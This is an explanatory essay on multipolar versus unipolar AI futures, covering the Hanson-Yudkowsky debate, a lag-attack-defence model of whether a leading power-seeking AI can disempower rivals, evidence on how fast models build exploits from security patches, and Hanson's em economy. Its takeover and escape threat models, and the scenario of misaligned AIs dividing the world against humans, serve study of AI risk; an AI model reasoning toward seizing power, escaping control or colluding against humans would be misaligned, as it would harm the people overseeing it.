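# Multipolar AI scenarios in long-term AI safety research, and the groups that study them

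## One powerful AI system or many: the terms and the early debate

A multipolar AI scenario is a future in which many powerful AI systems, or the many people and organisations that own them, share influence over the world and none can dictate to the rest. The opposite is a unipolar scenario, where one system or one owner ends up in charge. Researchers who work on the long-term safety of AI have disagreed for most of two decades about which to expect and which would be worse.

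In the better-known unipolar scenario, somebody builds an AI system far more capable than any human, its goals turn out to be slightly wrong, and it takes control. Multipolar scenarios, which involve many powerful systems, are different, partly because the systems may check one another and partly because some failures can happen without a faulty system. Two governments could each own an AI that does exactly what its government wants and still fight a war that neither wanted. Researchers call a system aligned when it reliably pursues what its principal wants, where the principal is the person, firm or state it acts for. It is therefore useful to ask whether a given multipolar disaster would still happen if every system were aligned in this sense. If it would, preventing it will take more than alignment.

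### What the terms mean

*Multipolar Scenarios*, a glossary entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of this discussion, defines a multipolar scenario as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world. This definition sets no time period, so it includes the present and even the hours before a takeover. It is clearer to keep the word "outcome" for a state that lasts. A multipolar outcome is a lasting state in which several AI systems, or several actors with AI systems, hold power and none can override the others. In a unipolar outcome, one AI system or one actor holds decisive power and keeps it. A close race between ten laboratories can go on for years and still end in a unipolar outcome.

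The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gave the name "singleton" to a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can stop any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A superintelligent machine (one far beyond human level) could be a singleton, as could a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another. The term is therefore broader than "unipolar outcome" as defined above. A world federation containing thousands of AI systems and thousands of owners would count as a singleton if its institutions could settle disputes and enforce the settlements.

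Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would form eventually. Human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and beyond, and he expected that surveillance and AI might make central control easier. He did not think the result would necessarily be good. A single agency at the top could end arms races and any race to burn up the resources of space. But a bad singleton would have no rivals or neighbours, whereas when a country ruins its economy today, rivals overtake it, some of its people emigrate, and its neighbours offer an example of something better.

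"Takeoff" means the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought these ideas to a wide public, Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. LessWrong's *AI takeoff* uses "hard takeoff" for anything from minutes to months, so a three-month takeoff could be hard by its definition and moderate by Bostrom's. The speed of a takeoff also doesn't determine how many projects are involved, since one project could lead throughout a slow takeoff and twenty could go through a fast one together.

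In the same book, a decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other assets large enough for "complete world domination". How large the lead must be depends on the rivals. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it. A state with a large nuclear arsenal can wreck much of the world without being able to rule it, so a multipolar outcome can be very dangerous even if it is stable in the sense that no one can dominate the rest.

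### Four things that "many AIs" can mean

People who expect many AIs may be counting different things. Some count developers, the companies and laboratories that train the systems. Some count states, which can seize or direct the developers on their territory. Others count designs, meaning systems that differ in architecture and training, and so perhaps in their goals. Others count running copies of a single model, of which there could be millions.

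These counts can easily differ. Ten developers in one country look like ten powers until the government takes control of them. Carl Shulman made this point in a 2008 blog debate, which Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He very much doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the issues would leave a firm with such a large breakthrough in private hands. The counts can also differ in the other direction, since a single developer may sell to a dozen states that are enemies.

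Many copies of one AI model are the case most likely to be mistaken for a multipolar scenario. A million copies start out with the same goals and blind spots, and if one owner runs them all, they all take orders from that owner. Bostrom's definition of a singleton already allows for this. He wrote that if all sufficiently advanced individuals came to hold fundamentally the same values, those individuals together with their values would be an "agency" in his broad sense and would constitute a singleton. Shulman made a more practical version of the argument about brain emulations, which are human minds copied into software. Ordinary humans can keep their wealth in a world of emulations only if the emulations are obedient, but anyone who can keep them that obedient can also use a controlled population of them to take over.

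Still, copies of an AI system don't necessarily act as one power. If two hostile armies buy the same model, its copies will work against each other. A copy that cares about its own survival, rather than that of similar systems, has no particular reason to favour other copies. Copies that keep learning may also develop different goals. One needs to count the independent sets of goals with real power behind them, and the number of machines running is a poor guide to that.

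### Could one project outrun the world?

From June to December 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky used the blog they shared to argue about whether a single AI project could get far ahead of all the others. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. Yudkowsky works on AI theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the debate as a book.

Yudkowsky thought that one AI system could become far cleverer than anything else around within weeks or hours. The review *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his own summary of the claim, a "fast, local increase in capability". Whether the increase is local matters for polarity, because if every AI in the world improved a thousandfold in the same week, none would have gained on the others.

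Yudkowsky's argument starts from a pattern in the history of life, in which the process making improvements stayed nearly fixed while its products got better. Natural selection produced cats, which did not redesign natural selection, and human brains produced science, which has so far not changed the brain's design. An AI able to rewrite its own design would have no fixed part, because each improvement would help it find the next one sooner. This growth would run away only above some threshold of ability; below it, the AI would get nowhere, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its brain. Yudkowsky admitted that he was reasoning by analogy, which could support qualitative predictions at best.

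Hanson answered with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the results to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team went on to develop the mouse and a working hypertext system, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, so a closed group falls behind.

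Engelbart's group is a good example but only weak evidence. Its engineers got better tools while their brains stayed the same, whereas Yudkowsky expected an AI to improve its own equivalent of the brain.

Hanson also made a broader argument, based on the three occasions he counted when growth sped up suddenly and permanently: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. In his view, each spread its gains more equally than the one before, because people had found better ways of sharing innovations. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he calls this record a "useful if weak" basis for prediction, which seems right given that it contains only three cases.

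The most useful result of the exchange may be Hanson's list of factors that affect how far the best competitor beats the others. The margin widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when past wins help a competitor win again. It narrows when information leaks, when competitors share standards or buy inputs from each other, and when each can find its own niche. Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added some of his own, chiefly how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its ability to compete. They agreed on many of the relevant factors but disagreed about how those factors would apply to AI.

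Yudkowsky then distinguished three kinds of technological landscape. In a smooth one, nobody gains a runaway lead even if nobody shares discoveries. In a steeper one, a leader pulls ahead if competitors hoard their discoveries, but not if they share them. In one with cliffs, a single further discovery can give someone the option of taking over, whatever was shared before. He placed AI in the third kind. Hanson thought this claim needed a far better argument than he had seen. He also worried about the effect of making it, because if enough people believe a technology is winner-take-all, they will hoard and race, and so make it winner-take-all. Yudkowsky replied that beliefs can have this effect only in the steeper landscape, where sharing determines whether a leader pulls ahead.

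Yudkowsky and Hanson also preferred different outcomes. Yudkowsky called the future without a singleton the "obviously abhorrent" one because he expected independent powers to waste enormous resources on defence and on seizing territory in space. If no AI could gain a runaway lead, he would have wanted a shared constitutional order under majority control. Hanson preferred competition within a system of peace and property.

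James Miller, another contributor, suspected that they were partly talking past each other. Hanson was describing the period just after brain emulations arrive, and Yudkowsky the period around an intelligence explosion. If a long gap separates the two, both could be right. Even so, the disagreement continued beyond the blog. In 2011 they debated in person whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. In his account of the evening, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson still found it "quite unlikely" that one team's new architecture could take it from tiny to world domination in a few weeks.

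### From Bostrom's book to a research list

*Superintelligence* simplified the case for a single winner by comparing how long a takeoff lasts with how far the second project trails the first. When nations raced to build nuclear weapons or long-range rockets, they were years apart. If AI projects are similarly far apart and a takeoff lasts days, the leader will finish its takeoff before the runner-up starts. If a takeoff lasts decades, several projects will go through it at once. Bostrom thought fast and moderate takeoffs were more likely than slow ones, so he expected a singleton unless the projects collaborated extensively beforehand, though he also gave a chapter to multipolar scenarios.

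Readers tested the arithmetic in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group thread that Katja Grace posted. One estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, noted that a thousandfold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments would probably confiscate a rich firm's assets long before the firm could seize theirs. He made an exception for an abrupt change in the importance of some resource, which might raise a company's share of the world's resources from 0.01% to 90%. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump, especially one that surprised most people, would bring a decisive advantage. Otherwise, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

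The people who took multipolar futures seriously still had no agenda for studying them. AI Impacts, a group that gathers evidence on how AI may develop, held a workshop on 26 January 2015 to collect ideas, which its *List of multipolar research projects* records in three parts.

On paths to multipolar scenarios, participants asked how far ahead the leading team tends to be in ordinary software development, and how often the lead changes, as a guide to what might happen with AI. They also wanted records of how "lumpy" past progress in AI had been, since big jumps favour a single winner. On outcomes, they asked whether humans who own capital could hold on to it while much faster minds lived through aeons of subjective time, and whether artificial agents could make and monitor commitments better than people can. They also proposed working out one scenario in detail, and noted that Hanson was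 already writing a book on brain emulations. Their questions on safety included whether methods for containing one AI, such as boxing it in or setting tripwires, would help when there are many, and whether competition would favour goal-directed agents over other designs.

AI Impacts labeled projects "concrete" if they had fairly clear questions and feasible methods. Seven of the nine projects on paths got the label, but only one of the thirteen on outcomes did, along with two sub-questions of another. So in 2015 people had some idea how to study whether a multipolar world would come about, but very little idea how to study what would happen in it.

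### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is a starting point for that harder part. Two small games recur in the literature. The better known is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which two suspects can each get a lighter sentence by betraying the other. Suppose two laboratories must each decide whether to test a new AI system carefully or rush it out. In each cell, the first number is the first laboratory's payoff and the second is its rival's; higher is better.

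| | Second lab tests | Second lab rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **First lab tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First lab rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The first lab does better by rushing whatever the second lab does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the second tests, and 2 instead of 1 if the second rushes. The same holds for the second lab, so both rush and get 2 each, though both could have had 3 by testing. "Rush, rush" is an equilibrium, meaning that neither lab can gain by changing its own choice alone. Moving to "test, test" would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off, but neither lab can make that move by itself. This problem doesn't require a disobedient AI. If each lab handed the decision to a perfectly aligned AI, the AIs would rush too, unless they could do something the labs couldn't, such as bind themselves to an agreement.

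Bach or Stravinsky is a different kind of problem, in which two friends want to go to a concert together. One prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky, but both would rather hear their less preferred composer together than their favorite alone.

| | Second picks Bach | Second picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First picks Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **First picks Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

This game has two acceptable outcomes, and both are equilibria because once the friends are at the same concert, neither wants to leave. Going from separate concerts to either shared one is a Pareto improvement. Going from Bach to Stravinsky is not, because the first friend loses by it, so the aim of making everyone better off doesn't determine which concert they should choose. If they cannot talk, they may end up in a third, worse equilibrium, in which each picks at random and goes to their favourite three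 times in five. They then miss each other 52% of the time and average 1.2 each, less than the 2 that either would get from meeting at the other's favourite concert.

Two states that both want an arms treaty, but each on its own terms, are in much the same position as the friends. The workshop's participants wondered about the power to make binding commitments. That power would solve the two laboratories' problem if each could bind itself to test on condition that the other did. It would less obviously help the friends, because each would like to commit first to their own favourite concert and leave the other to follow. If both commit at the same moment, both get nothing.

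## Can the first system shut out the rest? A model of lead, attack and defence

Bostrom expected a fast takeoff to produce a single winner, because the leader would finish before the runner-up had started. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein challenge this in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft they wrote for a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. In their model, the length of a takeoff does not affect how many powers survive it. The outcome depends on how long the leader needs to attack, how far behind the second system is, and how long the second system needs to defend itself.

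### Why takeoff time drops out

The model has two AI systems, each seeking power for its own ends. In this model, a takeoff starts when such a system comes into existence. It ends when the system is free to act, whether its makers released it or it escaped, and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence.

The outcome then depends on three durations. Lag time is the gap between the start of the first system's takeoff and the start of the second's. Attack time is how long a system needs after its takeoff to plan and carry out an attack. An attack here means anything that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence in place. Defence time is how long a system needs to set up that defence.

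Suppose the clock starts when the first system begins its takeoff. Its attack can land after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The second system starts later, so its defence is ready after the lag time, plus its own takeoff time, plus its defence time. The first system wins if

takeoff time + attack time < lag time + takeoff time + defence time

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels, leaving

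attack time < lag time + defence time

The outcome is unipolar if this holds and multipolar otherwise. The rule favours the attacker, because the defender starts late and so loses even if it works exactly as fast.

Takeoff time cancels only because the paper assumes it is the same for both systems. If the second system takes off a month faster than the first, its lag effectively shrinks by a month. The paper mentions one reason the times might differ, the "alignment tax", which is the capability a developer gives up to make a system safe. A careful leader might therefore be overtaken during takeoff.

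The model also leaves out how capable the two systems are at the moment of the attack, since an attack succeeds if and only if the rival has no defence. Bostrom thought relative capability mattered a great deal. In one of his examples, a takeoff lasts a year and the leader is six months ahead. Progress is slow for nine months and then very fast for three. The leader finishes three months before its rival reaches the fast phase, which Bostrom thought would give it a decisive strategic advantage. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the leader's only advantage would be its six-month head start.

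Bostrom's version seems more realistic on this point, and the paper suggests that later models could make the chance of victory depend on relative capability. Oddly, the second system also has no defence until its takeoff ends, even if competent engineers and a national army have been guarding it throughout. This tilts the model towards a single winner. The paper partly recognises this in one of its proposals, that developers find and patch weaknesses in advance to give defenders a head start.

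### Two worked examples

Nobody knows what the three durations would be, so the model represents each with a normal distribution, or bell curve, which has an average and a standard deviation that measures the spread. Together they give the distribution of the leader's margin, which is lag time plus defence time minus attack time. The outcome is unipolar when the margin is above zero. The margin's average comes from adding and subtracting the three averages in the same way. Its standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the three squared standard deviations.

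The paper gives two examples, shown here with standard deviations in brackets. The unit could be days.

| | Lag | Attack | Defence | Average margin | Spread of margin | Chance of a unipolar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Long lag, quick attack** | 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | 60 + 3 − 6 = 57 | √(9 + 1 + 1) ≈ 3.3 | almost 1 |
| **Short lag, slow attack** | 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 | √(9 + 9 + 1) ≈ 4.4 | about 0.003 |

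The leader practically always wins with a long lag and a quick attack, because the average margin is about 17 standard deviations above zero. With a short lag and a slow attack, the average margin is 2.75 standard deviations below zero, and the leader wins about three times in a thousand.

These results look more certain than they should, because the spreads are so narrow. Somebody who really thought that an attack by a superintelligence would take 30 days would hardly be confident that it would take between 24 and 36. If one triples every standard deviation in the second example, the chance of a unipolar outcome rises from 0.3% to about 18%. (This is rough, because such wide bell curves give some weight to negative durations.)

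The paper also offers a method that needs less precision, in which one only judges which duration is likely to be longest. The leader wins if either lag time or defence time alone is longer than attack time. In the paper's example, someone expects a lag of months, and attacks and defences that take days, with defence about twice as quick as attack. This person gives a 92% probability to the orderings in which attack time is not the longest, so the chance of a unipolar outcome is at least 92%. It could be higher, because the leader can also win when attack time is longest. For example, if the attack takes 10 days, the lag is 6 days and the defence takes 5, the attack arrives one day before the defence.

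Small changes can flip the result. Suppose attack time is 100, defence time 50 and lag time 51. The defence is ready at 50 + 51 = 101, so the attacker wins by 1. If scarce computing power makes both attacking and defending take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 while the defence is ready at 75 + 51 = 126, and both systems survive. Because scarcity slows the attack without lengthening the lag, the authors think that limiting AI systems' access to resources would favour a multipolar outcome.

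### When a failed attack is expensive

In the simple model the leader attacks as soon as it can. A real system might hold back if it thought it could fail, so in a second version the leader compares the value of winning, of failing, and of leaving its rival alone. If *p* is its own estimate of its chance of winning, it attacks when

*p* × (value of winning) + (1 − *p*) × (value of failing) > value of not attacking

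In an invented example, winning is worth 100 to the leader, not attacking is worth 40, and a failed attack is worth 20. The leader attacks if it thinks its chance of winning is above 25%. If failure would also bring retaliation and end valuable trade, making it worth −140, the leader needs to think its chance is above 75%. A leader that puts its chance at 60% would attack in the first case but not in the second.

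The defender's choice is easier, because losing is much worse for it than preparing a defence. It should defend itself whenever there is some chance the defence will be ready in time. The model therefore predicts that attackers will attack and defenders will defend, unless a failed attack carries a substantial penalty.

More rivals make the penalty larger, since more parties can retaliate or stop trading. They also make victory harder, because a unipolar outcome requires beating all of them. A leader with an independent 90% chance of beating each rival has a 59% chance of beating all of five rivals and a 35% chance of beating all of ten. But the chances are independent only if the rivals have different weaknesses. If all ten run the same software, one flaw might be enough to defeat them all.

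Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attacks. A system that may be second could be left without a defence if it spends its time on an attack and the real leader strikes. Even without this risk, an attack by the second system is unlikely to succeed, because it works only if attack time plus lag time is shorter than the leader's defence time.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it may be more feasible to change what AI systems believe and value than to change the three durations directly. For instance, developers could build systems that care much less about the distant future, which would make permanent control of the world less attractive to them. But the model is about systems that seek power for themselves, presumably because their developers failed to give them the intended goals. Developers who could reliably make such a system impatient could perhaps also have made it uninterested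 in power.

### How long are the leads now?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. By June 2026, 17 other models had led it, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that GPT-4 may have been an outlier, or that competition may have become much fiercer.

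The seven-week figure measures time at the top, which can understate the lag between rivals that the model needs. An AI model loses first place when any better one appears, even one from the same company. GPT-5 led for 61 days until OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro replaced it, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored higher than both, came out 103 days after GPT-5. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 held first place one after the other for 194 days in total. A company that released a slightly better model every week would have a very short median stay at the top, however far behind everybody else was. Time at the top can also overstate the lag, since a rival may have an equally good model that it hasn't released.

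A better measure of lag is the time the runner-up took to reach a level the leader had reached. On Epoch's figures, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 in April 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 when it came out 47 days later. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. The lag between these two leading companies was therefore also about seven weeks, though this is one pair of models and the agreement with the median is a coincidence.

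Other lags are longer. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average four months behind the best closed models in the first part of 2026. The right lag to use depends on who the rivals are. Seven weeks may be about right for two American companies, but for two states it would be more like seven months.

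These figures all describe commercial products, whereas the model's lag is the gap between two takeoffs, which could be longer or shorter. Suppose it were 47 days. Whether that is a long lead depends on how long an attack takes. With the quick attack of the first worked example (6 days to attack, 3 to defend), the leader strikes 44 days before the defence is ready, so even a close race can have a single winner. The second system would survive only if it were less than 3 days behind. If an attack takes a year, because the leader must first build factories and weapons, a system 47 days behind has 318 days to prepare after its takeoff.

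### How quick would an attack be?

The paper treats cyberattack as one of the main ways AI systems might fight. It suggests that the attacker has the advantage when both sides spend little. If each side can afford to find just one flaw in the defender's software, the defender is safe only if both find the same one. Higher spending may shift the balance towards defence, because a defender that finds nearly every flaw leaves the attacker few to exploit.

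Security patches give some evidence on timing. When a software company publishes a fix, an attacker can study it to find the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model 18 recent patches for the Firefox browser and 21 for the core of Windows. The model built working attacks from eight of the Firefox patches, and eight attacks on Windows that turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the slowest of the Windows attacks took about 5.7 hours to build. Defenders usually need longer, because they have to test a patch before installing it and many patches require downtime.

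The capability is also spreading. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, turned Firefox fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

In this narrow setting, attack time is shorter than defence time. If that held for whole AI systems, the leader would win however short its lead. But permanently disabling a rival AI is much harder than breaking into a browser, because the rival may have copies in several countries, staff who can pull out cables, and a government behind it. The attacker in the patch studies also has an unusual advantage, since the defender's patch in effect reveals where the flaw is. The studies are evidence that one step of an attack can be very quick, but they don't measure how long the whole attack would take.

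Leads in cyber skill may also differ from leads in general ability. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities, which shows how far a single release can jump. Its lead over the nearest rival was probably much smaller. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both made exceptionally large jumps in April 2026. AISI also regards the delay before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. The lag in the model therefore also helps defenders when they hold the lead.

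### Would research by AI widen the gap?

The case for a single winner is strongest if present leads would grow once AI systems do the research. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose supporters expect this. Once AI can do most or all AI research, they argue, the pace of progress will depend on the quality of the best available AI. Whoever has the best system will improve it fastest, so even a small lead will become insurmountable. The winner could then develop the means to disable every opponent with little loss to itself, such as cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating or defences against nuclear missiles.

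Supporters of this doctrine assume that the operators stay in control of their AI. The takeover they describe therefore requires an aligned system whose owner wants to dominate, rather than a misaligned one. The lag-attack-defence rule is the same whether the attacker is pursuing its own goals or its owner's.

The claim that a leader's relative advantage must grow requires a much stronger assumption than exponential growth. Suppose two projects both double their capability every month and one is three months ahead. The leader stays eight times as capable as its rival, although the absolute gap keeps growing. If capability doubles every six months instead, a three-month lead makes the leader only about 1.4 times as capable. For the ratio to grow, a more capable system must also have a shorter doubling time.

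Measurements so far don't show the lag of open-weight models clearly widening. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the lag of four months it found in 2026 as a slight widening from Epoch's October 2025 estimate of about three months. In cyber capabilities, The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI found the lag had shrunk from between six and ten months to between four and seven. Epoch's estimate for cyber in October 2026 was six to seven months. These estimates come from different tests and don't establish a trend in either direction. Even with a constant lag, open-weight models could fall further behind in capability, because if AI makes research twice as fast, four months covers twice as much progress as before.

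People who expect many powers to last give several reasons. The leader may not have time for many rounds of self-improvement. Training a new model takes perhaps three to six months, so a project that is four months ahead might complete only one extra round before its rivals begin theirs. To pull far ahead, it would have to double its capability in much less time than its lead lasts. Returns also seem to diminish, since each equal improvement in a model's predictive accuracy has so far required multiplying the resources used to train it. More chips and power stations take months or years to build, however capable the designer.

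Turning intelligence into power takes time as well. Elections are held every few years, and cornering the market in computer chips would probably take longer than a few months. By then, the rivals would have advanced AI of their own. A lead of a few months is long enough only for faster methods, such as sabotaging a rival's training run through a cyberattack.

Rivals can also ally against the leader. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, a player who gets ahead of computer opponents usually wins, because more land brings more people, who conquer more land. But human opponents notice the danger and join forces against the strongest player. AI systems might do the same, and a leader that could beat any one of them might then lose to half of them together.

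This is a good case against a sudden takeover, though the point about training time is weaker than the rest. It depends on AI improving itself the way companies now improve it, by training a new model from scratch. An AI that learned continuously, or rewrote the software around it, could go through many rounds of improvement in a month. A small lead might also compound slowly into dominance without any attack. Human empires and companies become harder to run as they grow, partly because their members pursue private interests. AI systems that share their thoughts directly and have the same goals might not have that problem. Much would then depend on whether the other systems formed an alliance in time.

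### Are many systems safer than one?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a multipolar outcome. In their example, each new AI system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If many systems survive, about 10% of them will be on humanity's side. They think the second outcome is better because people would have some powerful advocates and could gain influence through coalitions, as small states do.

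Whether it is better depends on how many advocates are needed. The chances below assume ten surviving systems, each with an independent 10% chance of being aligned.

| Aligned systems needed for humanity to be safe | Chance that at least this many of the ten are aligned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 6 (a majority) | 0.015% |

A single ruler has a 10% chance of being aligned, so ten systems are safer only if one or two aligned ones can protect everybody. If humanity needs three, a single ruler is slightly safer, and if it needs a majority, a single ruler is far safer. With many more systems, the aligned share settles close to 10%, so humanity is almost certainly safe if the necessary share is below 10% and almost certainly unsafe if it is above. The authors say that a "critical mass" must be aligned, but the thought experiment provides no reason to think that a tenth is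 enough. That probably depends on whether defence is easier than attack. One hostile system that can engineer a pandemic may do more harm than nine friendly ones can prevent.

The 10% chances are also unlikely to be independent. Developers train their systems with similar methods on similar data, and a method that fails in one laboratory may well fail in all of them. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all ten systems are aligned and a 90% chance that none is. Ten systems then give no better chance of alignment than one, and they add the danger of war between them. Greater variety among the systems would make their failures more independent and make it harder for one attacker to defeat them all. But as the paper points out, it could also make it harder to align them with one strategy.

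Another objection is that misaligned systems might ally with each other against humans. A war between them would waste resources that all of them want, and they could avoid it by dividing up the world, including the parts that people now own. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, the leading American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned and make a deal with each other at humanity's expense. If some of the systems were aligned, they might be able to demand a share for humans in such a deal, and even a small share of a vastly richer world could be plenty. But they would need enough power that the others could not leave them out.

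These possibilities are hard to fit into the model because it assumes that AI systems cannot avoid conflict by bargaining. The authors defend this assumption by citing the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational parties may fight if they have reasons to misrepresent their strength or cannot trust each other to keep a deal. A leader would still gain by attacking a weaker rival after it had made concessions, so the rival has no reason to make any. The authors accept that a multipolar outcome would become more likely if AI systems could make binding agreements.

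To estimate who wins, the paper assumes that AI systems will not make deals, but its argument that many systems are safer relies on coalitions between AI systems and people. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if the systems can keep agreements with humans, they can presumably keep them with one another. The misaligned majority could then use that ability to shut humans out. Humans may even be the hardest party to bargain with. Goldstein's later paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that failures of information and commitment are especially likely between AI and humanity, in part because people find it hard to measure what an AI can do or to see how it reasons. AI systems that understood each other better than people understood them could find it easier to make peace among themselves.

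Finally, the thought experiment is about systems that share humanity's values, which is a stronger condition than alignment with a principal. Ten systems that each faithfully served a different government might include none that acted for humanity as a whole, and those governments could still order the attacks that the model describes.

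## An economy of copied minds: Hanson's forecast and what competition does to values

If no system excludes the others, many powers have to coexist. The most detailed forecast of such a world is Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), a book on brain emulations that he was writing at the time of the 2015 workshop. Hanson assumes that this one technology has become cheap, and applies standard economics, physics and social science to work out how people and machines would live with it. He also assumes competitive markets and little regulation, partly because that makes the analysis easier.

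A brain emulation, or "em", is a computer model of a particular human brain. Engineers would scan the brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, then run a model that responds to signals as the original did. The em would have the habits and skills of the person scanned. Because it would be a computer file, anyone with spare hardware could copy it with its training intact, or run it a thousand times faster for about a thousand times the cost.

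### Why wages fall to the cost of running a copy

In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans*, Hanson gave a formula for an em's wage: the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus any premium needed to get a second productive em to compete for the job. If the wage rises above this, people can profit by making more copies, and they keep doing so until the profit is gone.

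These figures are invented to illustrate the formula. An em accountant needs $10,000 of hardware and energy a year, training costs $50,000 for each year of its career, and the premium is $2,000. A human accountant needs $20,000 a year to live.

| | Hardware | Training per copy | Premium | Yearly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One copy** | $10,000 | $50,000 | $2,000 | $62,000 |
| **1,000 copies** | $10,000 | $50 | $2,000 | $12,050 |
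| **1,000 copies, hardware at half price** | $5,000 | $50 | $2,000 | $7,050 |

A human worker can undercut a single em but not a thousand copies of it, and this disadvantage grows as hardware gets cheaper. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware once 1,000 people have been scanned and ems compete for the same jobs. Employers would save more by using temporary copies, because a copy that works for eight hours and then ends uses a third as much hardware per hour worked as one that also rests for sixteen.

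A government could set a minimum wage, but Hanson thinks its territory would then lose business to others, and employers would run hidden copies. Strong global coordination could limit copying, though it would need intrusive surveillance. So the low wage results partly from there being many powers, and a singleton could prevent it if it wanted to.

### How fast the economy would grow

A firm today can build machines faster than society can raise and train people to run them, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson argues that an em economy removes this main limit on growth because its factories make the workers too. He estimates that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foragers and every thousand years under farmers, and that it now doubles every fifteen years. An em economy might double in a month or less. At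 one doubling a month, it would be about 17 million times larger after two years.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that Hanson doesn't have it. Hanson bases his estimate on the time today's factories would need to reproduce their own mass and on the short record of past eras that he had also used against Yudkowsky. That is thin support for a figure of one month. The claim that growth would speed up greatly is better supported, because it follows from ordinary growth theory once machines can replace workers.

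Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, an older paper that covers any machine able to do human work, had already derived it. Output in this model depends on human labour, computers, other capital and the general level of technology. The labour weight says how much output rises when labour does, and likewise for the other inputs. Steady growth is then

growth = (technology growth + labour weight × population growth + computer weight × yearly fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − capital weight − computer weight)

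He set the weights at 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for capital and 0.02 for computers. Technology grows by 1% a year and population by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7% a year. This gives

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3%

a doubling every 16 years, which is close to experience. When computers can do all human jobs, labour becomes something one buys as hardware, so its weight moves to computers:

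(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45%

In the model, output now doubles every 18 months, or in less than six months if the weights are a fifth larger. The prediction of faster growth is therefore much more reliable than the exact rate. The paper also mentions a projection of historical trends that put the median date for such a speed-up at around 2025, which has passed without one.

### Horses, owners and population

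Hanson expects humans to lose their wages but live comfortably on investments in the em economy. Their share of the world's wealth would fall while the total they own would rise quickly. People without assets would depend on charity from other humans or from ems.

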